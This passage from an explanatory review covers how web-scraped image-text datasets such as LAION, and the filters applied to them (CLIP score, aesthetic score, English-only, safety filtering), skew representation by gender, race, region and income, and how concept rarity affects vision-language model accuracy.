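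The tone of the captions follows a similar pattern. The researchers scored it with VADER, which uses a word list and rules to rate text from negative to positive. Among the non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%, and the lowest average score, at 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people. The difference between men and women held when the researchers used a trained sentiment classifier.

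Captions with a positive tone can still be disrespectful. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues reported pornography and misogyny in LAION-400M. In 2023, they ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of 3.2 million of its captions and 12 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and found more hateful text in the larger dataset. They had no labels for the people shown. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the analysis on all of LAION-400M using their own labels, and found that captions of women scored higher than captions of men for hatefulness, aggression and targeting of a person or group. Part of this difference may come from the classifier, whose training focused on hate against women and immigrants. Many of the high-scoring captions were sexual, and VADER can rate such a caption as positive if it calls the woman beautiful.

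### Topics tied to each group

The crime words were chosen to test an association that researchers already suspected. To find associations without choosing words first, Girrbach and colleagues had an LVLM write a paragraph about each labelled person and turned the paragraphs into embeddings. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each embedding from a small number of features, each of which often corresponds to a recurring theme, such as a sport. They matched each feature to the five most similar labels in a list of 2,392 topics, counted how often it was active for each group, and calculated PMI from these counts. The table gives some of the topics with the highest scores.

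| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | comics, video games, martial arts | comics, school and languages, pets and dolls |
| Latino | bullfighting, luxury cars, soccer | luxury cars, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
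| South Asian | kabaddi (a team sport), cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, ageing | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Sports topics are more common for men, and culture topics for women. Many of the other topics are regional. Several of the topics for White people, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, could apply to anyone, which Girrbach and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset treats White people as the default. They also object that the topics portray the Middle East as a region at war and Southeast Asia as underdeveloped.

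The regional topics are weaker evidence than they appear. Because the race classifier's training examples came from searches for country names, it may have learned to recognise a South Asian person partly by cricket clothes or a temple, which would then put cricket and temples among that group's topics. Some matches also come from words with more than one meaning. Southeast Asian people scored highly for the programming language Java because of the island of Java, and "curling", a top topic for Black women, probably comes from descriptions of curly hair. The published scores add up results from 20 ways of grouping the topics, so they can be used to rank topics but not to calculate how many times more often than expected a topic appears.

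### Age and emotion in LAION-5B

Girrbach and colleagues did not label age, so the best evidence on age comes from Dominguez-Catena and colleagues. They obtained 464,161 pictures from 1,004,277 sampled links and had 79,902 faces after discarding small ones. People aged 20 to 39 were strongly over-represented. By FairFace's labels, women were over-represented below age 30 and men above it. With DeepFace, which tends to estimate higher ages, this change came at 40. For women aged 20 to 29, Z was 0.35 with FairFace.

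The only association between gender and race that appeared with both classifiers was a shortage of Middle Eastern women, with a Z of −0.32 using FairFace. For Black women, there was a shortage using DeepFace but a slight surplus using FairFace, so the sample doesn't establish either.

The researchers also ran a facial expression classifier. Men were overrepresented among faces classified as angry (Z = 0.42), and women among faces classified as happy (Z = 0.19). If men make up about 59% of all faces, a Z of 0.42 means they make up about 76% of the angry ones. Associations between expression and race were weaker and depended more on the classifier.

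The confidence interval for anger is narrow, from 0.40 to 0.43, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the labels. The expression classifier is right about 66% of the time on its own benchmark. If the people who labeled its training data saw anger more readily in men, it will overcount angry men. Errors in gender labels can have the same effect, as DeepFace's errors on unhappy women showed. The Z of 0.42 comes from FairFace, which was much more reliable on such faces, so misread gender is probably not the main explanation, but misread emotion could still be a large part of it.

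The multilingual part of LAION-5B included somewhat more older people and slightly more racial diversity than the English part, but an even larger share of men. The difference may be small partly because much of the multilingual part comes from European-language websites. Russian, French, German and Spanish together account for 31% of it.

### Where the imbalance comes from

Some of the imbalance begins with who publishes pictures online. Girrbach and colleagues counted the captions containing a country's name or adjective in LAION-400M, a dataset whose captions are mostly English. China came first with 1.78 million pictures, followed by France with 1.71 million, the United States with 1.67 million and India with 1.59 million. India has about twenty times as many people as France but fewer pictures, so France has over twenty times as many pictures per inhabitant. Countries in Africa, South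 America and Southeast Asia were also under-represented relative to their populations.

Counting only pictures with a detected person changes the order. The United States then leads with 603,457, just ahead of India with 601,939, and China falls to fourth place. Only 24% of the pictures with China in the caption show a person, compared with 38% for India.

Country names in captions are a rough guide to where pictures come from. An American posting a wedding photograph has little reason to write "United States" in the caption, whereas a travel site will name the country it describes. Captions about French doors or bone china may also inflate the totals for France and China. The counts therefore reflect which countries people write about in English more than where the photographers live.

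LAION also left out pictures without alt-text, so it excludes family albums without descriptions but includes every picture from a shop or news site that describes them all. This may help explain the crime-word results. If people from the Middle East appear on English-language websites mainly in news of war and terrorism, their captions will contain crime words even if every caption is accurate. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by sorting the labelled people by type of website.

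Captions also leave out whatever the writer takes for granted. Linguists call a category marked when speakers name it, and unmarked when they treat it as the default. In a study that Girrbach and colleagues summarise, Wolfe and Caliskan looked for this pattern in CLIP. They compared each face with the text "a photo of a person" and with versions that added an age, gender or race. The plain text was more often the closest match for White, male and middle-aged people, probably because CLIP learned from captions whose writers specified these attributes less often.

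In Seshadri and colleagues' study, women made up a much smaller share of engineers where the caption did not specify gender, so caption writers evidently mentioned gender more often when the engineer was a woman. This difference in captioning changes what a model can learn from the word "engineer" alone, even if the number of women in the dataset stays the same. It also misleads audits that search only the text, because a search for "woman engineer" and "man engineer" misses men whose captions don't mention their gender.

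## How data filters change who remains

Before training a model, developers discard most of the image-text pairs they have scraped. They score each pair with a program, as LAION did with CLIP, and drop every pair below a threshold. Even a filter with no rule about people can remove some groups much more often than others. Developers still have good reasons to filter. Much alt-text is useless, and a survey cited in *Who's in and who's out?* found that 10.9% of the images with alt-text on a million popular home pages had non-descriptive text, such as "blank". Models trained on filtered pairs also do better on standard image-recognition tests. Some pictures, like the abuse images in LAION-5B, are illegal to possess, and a generator trained on others would learn to produce pornography or gore.

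### How a small difference in scores grows

Suppose that two equally large groups of pictures have CLIP scores that follow bell curves. Group A averages 0.20 and group B 0.19, and both have a standard deviation of 0.04. The two curves overlap by about 90%. The share of a group that survives a threshold *t* is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where μ is the group's average, σ its standard deviation, and Φ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

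| Threshold | Group A kept | Group B kept | Group B's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 84% | 77% | 48% |
| 0.22 | 31% | 23% | 42% |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 35% |

A lenient threshold hardly changes the balance between the groups. At the strictest threshold, a picture from group A is almost twice as likely to pass as one from group B, although the groups' average scores differ by only 0.01. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but a stricter threshold usually increases the imbalance there too.

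### Filtering by CLIP score

*Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million of the project's image-text pairs, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and compared how often pairs from different groups passed.

Of the English captions, 48% passed the filter. Captions that mention a woman or women passed more often, at 61%. Captions that mention LGBTQ+ people, with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender", passed less often, at around 30%, which is among the lowest rates for the identity words. The rate for all pairs was also around 30%, but English captions are the fairer comparison.

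For faces, however, the filter reduced women's share. Amazon's Rekognition software labelled about 11,000 pictures that each showed a single face, and women made up 41% of these faces before filtering and 38% after. The two results are compatible, because a caption with the word "woman" probably describes its picture, which helps the picture pass the filter, while many pictures of women have captions that don't mention them. Women aged 40 to 69 lost the most, with about 22% of their pictures passing, compared with 28% of men's in the same age range. Under age 20, pictures of girls and young women passed slightly more often than those of boys and young men, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

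The researchers call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter removes an already scarce group at a higher rate. Race doesn't fit this pattern well. White faces made up two-thirds of the sample, but Black faces passed the filter at the highest rate, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. The researchers grouped the faces by race by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of faces of people who had reported their own race.

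The filter can also strengthen stereotypical associations. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned a man, and captions containing "queen" more often when they mentioned a woman. The largest gaps were 10 to 20 percentage points. However, the researchers picked these words for their large gaps, and a word needed only 100 captions to be included. The words with higher pass rates for men also include "texas" and "comfortable", so some of the gaps are probably noise.

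Language makes a larger difference. English captions made up about 36% of the raw sample but roughly 57% of the filtered data, because they passed at a high rate. Pairs from Western websites also mostly passed more often, which the study describes as Western bias, although among the countries with enough data, pairs from websites hosted in India had the highest pass rate, at 43%, and those from Japan the lowest, at 10%. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and other countries shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared. Much of the apparent Western bias is therefore a bias toward English, the language of CLIP's training captions.

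Pass rates also differed by type of website. About 65% of pairs from stock-photo sites passed, compared with 15% from social networks. This probably replaces some of the pictures people post of themselves with posed pictures of models. A filter meant to improve quality can also add to the legal risk, because stock-photo companies sell licences for their images.

All these figures are correlations. If pictures of one group come more often from websites with careless alt-text, even an unbiased filter would remove more of them. The researchers did not train models on the filtered data, so their study doesn't show how much the missing pictures would affect a trained model.

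In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared training on 5 billion English image-text pairs selected by CLIP with training on a random sample of 5 billion English pairs. The model trained on the CLIP-filtered pairs did better on tests with mostly Western images but worse on tests of cultural diversity. The two datasets were the same size and in the same language, so the filter's choice of pairs must explain the difference. A filter they trained on multilingual data also reduced cultural diversity, so the problem isn't unique to CLIP.

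Skipping the filter does not remove gender bias, though. Models trained on raw web data matched random pictures with "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs did not change this.

### Filtering by aesthetic score

Developers of image generators often want attractive pictures as well as accurate captions. LAION selected such pictures with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses a picture's CLIP embedding to estimate how people would rate it on a scale from 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 1.2 billion LAION-5B pictures with English captions score at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of them score at least 6.5. The higher threshold keeps about one in 1,900 of the pictures that pass the lower one, so even slight preferences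 in the predictor can have large effects on which pictures remain.

Taylor and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which identity words appear unusually often in the captions of the top-scoring pictures. Words for women had the highest PMI, while words for men and LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected. The scoring also favoured mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians over mentions of Jews and Muslims. Of the captions for the 625,000 top pictures, 15,706 mention a woman or women, 102 contain "gay", 20 "lesbian" and 9 "transgender", and none contains "non-binary".

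Results for race are harder to interpret. The words "white" and "Latino", with their variants, both had a PMI of −0.95, meaning they appeared at most about half as often as expected. But "white" appeared in 9,617 of the top captions and "Latino" in 26. In DataComp, "white" mostly described clothing, and the same is probably true here.

The preference for women may partly reflect where the pictures come from. About 52% of the top-scoring pictures come from 25 web domains, many of which are sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work. If such sites have more portraits of women than of men, a predictor that gives their style higher scores will also give women higher scores. Comparing captions within a single site would help separate the effect of the source from a preference for women in itself.

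Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. No work from the museum's departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored that high.

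The researchers see a preference for Western and Japanese art, but the type of object explains at least part of it. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works scored 6.5 or higher, and that department had the lowest median score. Only one of the 37,709 works of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5. Photographs of vases and statues score badly even when the objects are European. Comparing only paintings from different cultures would be a fairer test of cultural preference.

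Among paintings, the predictor gives higher scores to realistic works. On WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the score is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

They traced the predictor's training to three sets of ratings:

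| Images | Number | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an English-language competition website | 255,530 | Its members, with about 210 ratings per image |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom gave 87% of the ratings |
| LAION pictures, chosen to improve scores for images with text | 26,730 | 18 volunteers |

The median number of ratings per image is one for both the AI-generated images and the LAION pictures. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and said he weighted the three sets by his own taste. The documentation for the AI-generated images includes an assumption that their raters lived mostly in the United States and Europe, but nobody surveyed them. The large share of photographs is consistent with the predictor's tendency to score realistic images higher. Showing that the raters' backgrounds caused its other tendencies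 would require retraining it on ratings from different people.

A direct test of skin tone found little bias. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 real photographs of faces, in small steps. The predictor's scores fell with both lighter and darker skin. They fell by a similar amount when Xu changed the brightness of everything except the skin, so the predictor seems to penalise the editing itself. A slight preference for lighter skin remained. The same method had suggested a strong preference for darker skin on AI-generated faces, so an audit based only on generated faces can be very misleading. Xu's experiment does not test the findings about captions that mention women, men or LGBTQ+ people.

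Developers continue to filter by aesthetic score. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes it as the most aggressive filter in building a new dataset, after an initial selection by image size. The paper defends the choice with sample pictures, in which low-scoring images tend to be colourless or crowded with text and high-scoring ones look more professional. The samples are a reasonable argument for removing clutter, but they don't show which people and cultures the filter also removes.

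### Keeping only English captions

Many developers keep only pairs with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of this filter by training versions of SigLIP on three datasets. One had only English captions, one had captions in all languages, and one had the same images as the multilingual set with every caption translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, and the team repeated each training run three times. The table shows the average accuracy on four tests.

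| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Identifying the country of a picture | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| Naming objects in ImageNet, a mostly Western test set | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, it mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower. It was also 32.5 percentage points less accurate on objects from the poorest households than on objects from the richest, compared with a gap of 27.4 points for the model trained on translated captions.

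The untranslated multilingual data made almost no difference on the household-object test. That test uses English names, so a model may recognise an object but fail to connect it with the English word. The country test avoids this problem by using only image embeddings, to which Pouget and colleagues fitted a simple classifier with up to 25 example pictures per country. On this test, both multilingual datasets gave much better results than English-only data, which shows that the English-only model had learned less about how places differ visually.

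The loss on ImageNet helps explain why developers filter by language, since those who choose data by ImageNet scores will prefer the English-only set. But a model trained first on the translated data and then briefly on English-only pairs matched the English-only model on ImageNet and remained about two points better on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues found the same overall pattern after a quality filter removed about 60% of the pairs.

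This result and those from Wang and colleagues show that filtering can change what a trained model recognises. But both teams trained models that match images with text, so their results do not show whom an image generator would depict.

### Removing sexual and violent images

The clearest evidence about generators comes from the safety filter OpenAI used to remove sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data, which *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described in 2022. OpenAI set the filter to catch nearly all such images and accepted many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

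To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model showed more men than women, while the filtered one showed almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested two reasons: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the filter itself may have been biased.

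The drop in captions seems too small to explain the CEO images alone. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined total afterwards. The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of pictures than from others, or the CEO prompt may be an extreme case. OpenAI published no counts of the generated images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

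To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a simple classifier, built on a small CLIP model, to estimate whether an image *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight was

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gave an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight was 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counted four times in training. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn which broad kinds of pictures had become scarce instead of relearning the filter's exact rule.

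After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, its output became much closer to the unfiltered model's, which suggests that the filter had caused the extra bias. But the method only restores the original proportions, so a model that mostly showed male CEOs before filtering would still do so. It also gives the remaining pictures of women more weight but doesn't recover the variety of those removed.

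According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company later made its filters for sexual imagery less selective, which enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. A looser filter leaves more sexual imagery in the data, so the system has to rely more on later safeguards, such as ChatGPT's refusal of some prompts.

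## How rarity in the data becomes recognition error

A model can recognize something poorly because the training data contains few examples of it, even when filters removed none and no stereotype is involved. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP models correctly classify 60% to 80% of the pictures in ImageNet, but fewer than 10% of those showing a night snake, one of its 1,000 categories. The likely reason is that few web pictures show night snakes. Testing this requires counting how often each category appears in the training data.

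### Counting concepts

Researchers use "concept" for anything a test asks a model to recognise or draw, such as a goldfish, a Boeing 707 or brushing teeth. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and searched for them in five datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. They reduced the words in the captions to their dictionary forms and indexed the captions by word. For a concept of several words, such as "letter opener", they kept the captions containing all of them. They searched the images with RAM++, a model that tags pictures, giving it a short description of each concept. A picture counted only if RAM++ gave the concept a probability above 0.7. The main frequency count includes only pairs with the concept in both image and caption.

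Parashar and colleagues searched only captions but handled synonyms and ambiguous words more carefully. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms, so that "running shoes" would count as sneakers, and then had the language model Llama 2 discard captions that used a word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for tiger. They adjusted the definitions they gave Llama 2 until more than 85% of the captions it kept in a test sample were correct. This method misses anything a picture shows but its caption doesn't mention.

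Both teams found a long-tailed distribution, in which a few concepts are very common and most are rare. More than two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted had almost negligible frequencies relative to dataset size. Largely the same concepts were rare in every dataset, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets, so switching to another web dataset won't help much.

OpenAI's cap of 20,000 pairs per search phrase can't add examples of rare concepts. Parashar and colleagues examined the search statistics from MetaCLIP, a project that recreated OpenAI's method. The average phrase matched only about 1,200 pairs, and more than half matched fewer than 50.

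### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models on 17 classification tests and two retrieval tests. The tests were "zero-shot", which means that the models received the names of the categories but no example pictures. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$A(f) = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} f$$

Here *A* is the accuracy on a concept, *f* is the number of matching pairs in the training data, and β is how many percentage points *A* gains each time *f* grows tenfold. The table shows the average accuracy of three models with the same image network, each trained on a different dataset.

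| Matching pairs per concept | CC3M (3 million pairs) | CC12M (12 million) | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 70.7% |

Suppose LAION-400M has 5,000 pairs for one concept and 50 for another. The second is 100 (10²) times rarer, so the formula puts its accuracy 2β lower. From the table, its accuracy is about 57% instead of 71%, a difference of nearly 14 points, and β is about 6.8. Closing the gap would take 4,950 more pairs of the rare concept. The same number of extra pairs would raise the common concept by only about 2 points, and raising it by 14 would take 495,000. If the relation is causal, new pairs are therefore far more useful for rare concepts than for common ones, but pairs for rare concepts are hard to find.

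The table also shows that the LAION-400M model classified about half of the pictures correctly even for concepts with no matching pairs. Either the search missed some pairs, or the model used what it had learned from related concepts. The size of the whole dataset matters too, because the LAION-400M model recognised concepts with 10 to 100 pairs as accurately as the CC12M model recognised those with 1,000 to 10,000. So the formula is better for ranking concepts within a dataset than for predicting how many pairs a new model would need.

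The evidence for image generators is weaker. Udandarao and colleagues tested 24 of them, mostly with automatic scores for how well an image fits the prompt and how attractive it is, though attractiveness doesn't measure accuracy. The human ratings they took from an earlier benchmark showed no consistent trend. Their own small study is more convincing. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 360 public figures, and six people compared the results with real photographs. The likeness was better for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions, and it again improved roughly with the logarithm of that frequency.

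### Household objects by country and income

Two photo collections test whether models recognise everyday objects equally well around the world. Dollar Street has 38,479 pictures from homes in 63 countries and records each household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 after adjusting for local prices. GeoDE has pictures of 40 kinds of object from several world regions.

Wang and colleagues used both Dollar Street and GeoDE in their study of dataset size. They trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion different image-text pairs. Each training run used 100 billion pairs in total, so the smaller datasets were repeated. The table shows the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, between income groups in Dollar Street and between regions in GeoDE.

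| Model | Income gap: 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion | Region gap: 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces these disparities. That is a fair conclusion for regions, although the changes are small. The gap between income groups clearly narrowed only for the smallest model and stayed near 30 points for the others.

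The log-linear relation may explain why the gap between common and rare concepts remains as datasets grow. A larger random sample of the web multiplies the count of every concept by about the same factor, so common and rare concepts gain the same number of points. To close the gap, developers would have to change the proportions of concepts as well as the total amount of data.

The regional gap is probably smaller on GeoDE because it is an easier test. The largest model trained on 100 billion pairs made errors on 4.8% of GeoDE's pictures, compared with 47.4% of Dollar Street's, which leaves little room for error rates to differ between regions.

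### Whether newer models have narrowed the gaps

Newer models have made more progress on rare concepts than on poor households. Udandarao and colleagues built the "Let It Wag!" test from 290 of the rarest concepts in their count, including eggnog, letter openers and many bird species. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on this test, a gap of 30 points. The best of the 40 models they tested, which was larger and trained on newer, filtered data, scored 83.4% and 71.9%, a gap of less than 12 points.

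*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that Google's SigLIP 2 model correctly classified 55.2% of Dollar Street's pictures of household objects, compared with 52.1% for a SigLIP model of the same size. When both models were given ten examples per region, SigLIP 2 identified the region of 44.4% of GeoDE pictures, compared with 36.2% for SigLIP. But the accuracy gap between income groups hardly changed. *STAMP* (2026), which compares many models on a 1,600-picture version of Dollar Street, found that better models gained more percentage points on higher-income homes than on lower-income ones. That version covers only incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it leaves out the extremes.

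A broader test of unusual concepts found no steady progress. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on 560 phrases, including recent inventions, fictional things and culturally specific objects. They counted a concept as recognised if the similarity between picture and phrase exceeded a threshold, set so that about 95% of ordinary pictures fall below it for every phrase. Models released in 2022 recognised 73.6% on average, and those released in 2025 recognised 72.5%. On a harder subset, the average rose from 22.8% for 2021 models to 52.4% for 2025 models. Much of that rise may be because the researchers chose pictures for the subset that one of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models matched poorly, which put that year's models at a disadvantage. The concepts were chosen to be unusual, but nobody counted them in the training data.

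Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on products grouped by how many pictures of them exist online. GPT-4 identified 51.3% of products with thousands of pictures and 32.0% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500. Gemini identified 48.0% and 30.0%. These figures are imprecise because the groups had only 150 and 100 test images, and they may be out of date because both companies have since released stronger models.

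### Is rarity really the cause?

Rare concepts also differ from common ones in ways that could produce the same correlation. For example, a dataset with many pictures of a concept is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with a model trained on a 200-million-pair version of LAION from which the 50 million pairs most similar to test images had been removed. Accuracy fell, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in a model trained only on synthetic pictures and captions.

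Unfamiliar names explain some of the accuracy gap between rare and common concepts. They are a better explanation for errors on rare concepts than words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "crane". Udandarao and colleagues found such ambiguity mainly among very common concepts, where it lowers accuracy and so weakens the link between frequency and accuracy. Parashar and colleagues replaced each category name with its most common synonym, such as "ATM" for "cash machine", and left the model and pictures unchanged. Across nine tests, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 56.9% on the rarest fifth of categories and from 65.7% to 67.8% on the rest. The gap shrank from 13.2 to 10.9 points, so unfamiliar names account for about a sixth of it. Changing names also helped image generators. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL gave a bird the wrong colours when it was called a "bank swallow" but drew it correctly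 when it was called a "sand martin", another name for the same species.

Poor captions are a less likely explanation. Udandarao and colleagues found that the image and caption shared no concept in about 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, a dataset from the photo site Flickr. They excluded such mismatches from their main count, and the trend was similar whether they counted concepts in images, captions or both.

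Rare concepts may also be difficult to recognise in themselves, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Many of the concepts in "Let It Wag!" are bird species or aircraft models that look much like others. The best way to separate difficulty from rarity is to change how often a concept appears in training and test the model on the same pictures. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) did this by showing a model rare concepts more often during training. The model did better on rare ImageNet categories than one trained on twice as many samples in the usual proportions, and lost almost no accuracy on common ones. This is good evidence that rarity itself causes errors, but some common categories still had low accuracy, so difficulty matters too.

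Unusual combinations can also cause errors when each part is common. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how strongly pairs of concepts were associated in LAION-400M using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which accounts for how common each concept is on its own. On generated images of these pairs, CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the pairs with the lowest PMI than for those with the highest. Some of this difference may come from the image generator, which could also be worse at drawing unusual combinations.

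Dollar Street's labels also help explain the income gap, because they give a picture's topic even when the object has a different name. A straw mat can be labeled "bed", and a picture of charcoal used to clean teeth in Malawi is labeled "toothpaste". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found such mismatches in about 38% of cases, though it relied largely on AI models to identify the objects.

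CLIP then searched for pictures by function, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep". This reduced the gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of relevant pictures found by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 with SigLIP 2. However, CLIP also found fewer relevant pictures overall, which can shrink a gap without improving results for anyone. Combining name and function clearly improved results for poorer homes, with only slight losses for richer ones, so part of the original gap came from the labels.

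Picture quality could also contribute to the income gap. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reports that a GPT model, tested on product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, recognised 98.5% of products in good pictures and 74.9% in poor ones. If photographs from poorer homes are darker or more cluttered, models will make more errors on them even if the objects are common in the training data. But labels and picture quality can't explain the whole gap, because in the experiment by Pouget and colleagues, adding translated captions from other languages to the training data narrowed it by about five points on the same test pictures.

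## Stereotyped associations in CLIP and how far the data predict them

How often a concept appears in the training data affects how well CLIP recognises it. The people who appear with the concept also influence what CLIP associates it with, such as whether the embedding of the word "nurse" is closer to those of pictures of women than to those of pictures of men. Researchers can measure these associations directly from the embeddings, without generating any images.

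### The association test

The usual test compares one word with a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men. For a word *c*, the effect size is

$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_M}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_M$ are the word's average cosine similarities with the pictures of women and of men, and σ is the standard deviation of its similarities with all the pictures.

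Suppose "nurse" has cosine similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 with two pictures of women, and 0.20 and 0.18 with two pictures of men. The averages are 0.23 and 0.19, so the difference is 0.04. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four values, about 0.022, gives an effect of about 1.8. A positive effect means the word is closer to the pictures of women than to those of men, and a negative effect means the reverse.

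Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable, but the result doesn't show how large the original difference is. Similarities of 0.2103 and 0.2101 for one group and 0.2099 and 0.2097 for the other also give an effect size of 1.8. With two groups of equal size, the effect size can't exceed 2, so 1.8 means the groups hardly overlap, even if the gap between them is tiny.

The pictures of women and men can also differ in ways other than gender. Hausladen and colleagues, whose work Girrbach and colleagues summarise, used artificial faces to vary one attribute at a time. They found that facial expression can have more influence than age on the social traits CLIP associates with a face. If the women in a set of ordinary photographs smile more than the men, CLIP may associate "friendly" more strongly with women because of the smiles.

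### The retrieval test

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to retrieve photos of faces. They compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in categories such as occupation, crime and religion, and put each word into a prompt such as "a photo of a/an ambitious person". They then ranked the faces in the FairFace dataset by their similarity to the prompt and counted how many of the top 100 came from each demographic group. FairFace has similar numbers of people from each group, so a model that doesn't associate the word with a particular group should return a similar mix.

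To sum up the counts, they used normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g \log p_g$$

Here *G* is the number of groups and $p_g$ is the share of the top 100 from group *g*. The score is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if everyone belongs to one group. Moderate imbalances hardly lower it. A split of 60 men to 40 women still scores 0.97, and 80 to 20 scores 0.72. The score also doesn't show which group is more common.

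The top 100 faces are about a thousandth of FairFace, so this test magnifies small differences, as a strict data filter does. If the similarities follow bell curves and women's average is half a standard deviation higher than men's, women will fill about 85 of the 100 places. The test reflects fairly well what someone searching with CLIP would see, but it is less informative about how CLIP treats a typical face.

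Hamidieh and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP. Gender bias was strongest for occupations, and racial bias for religion, politics and education. In the version trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, more than half of the faces returned for "homemaker" were Indian women. Counting only gender or only race would have missed this combination.

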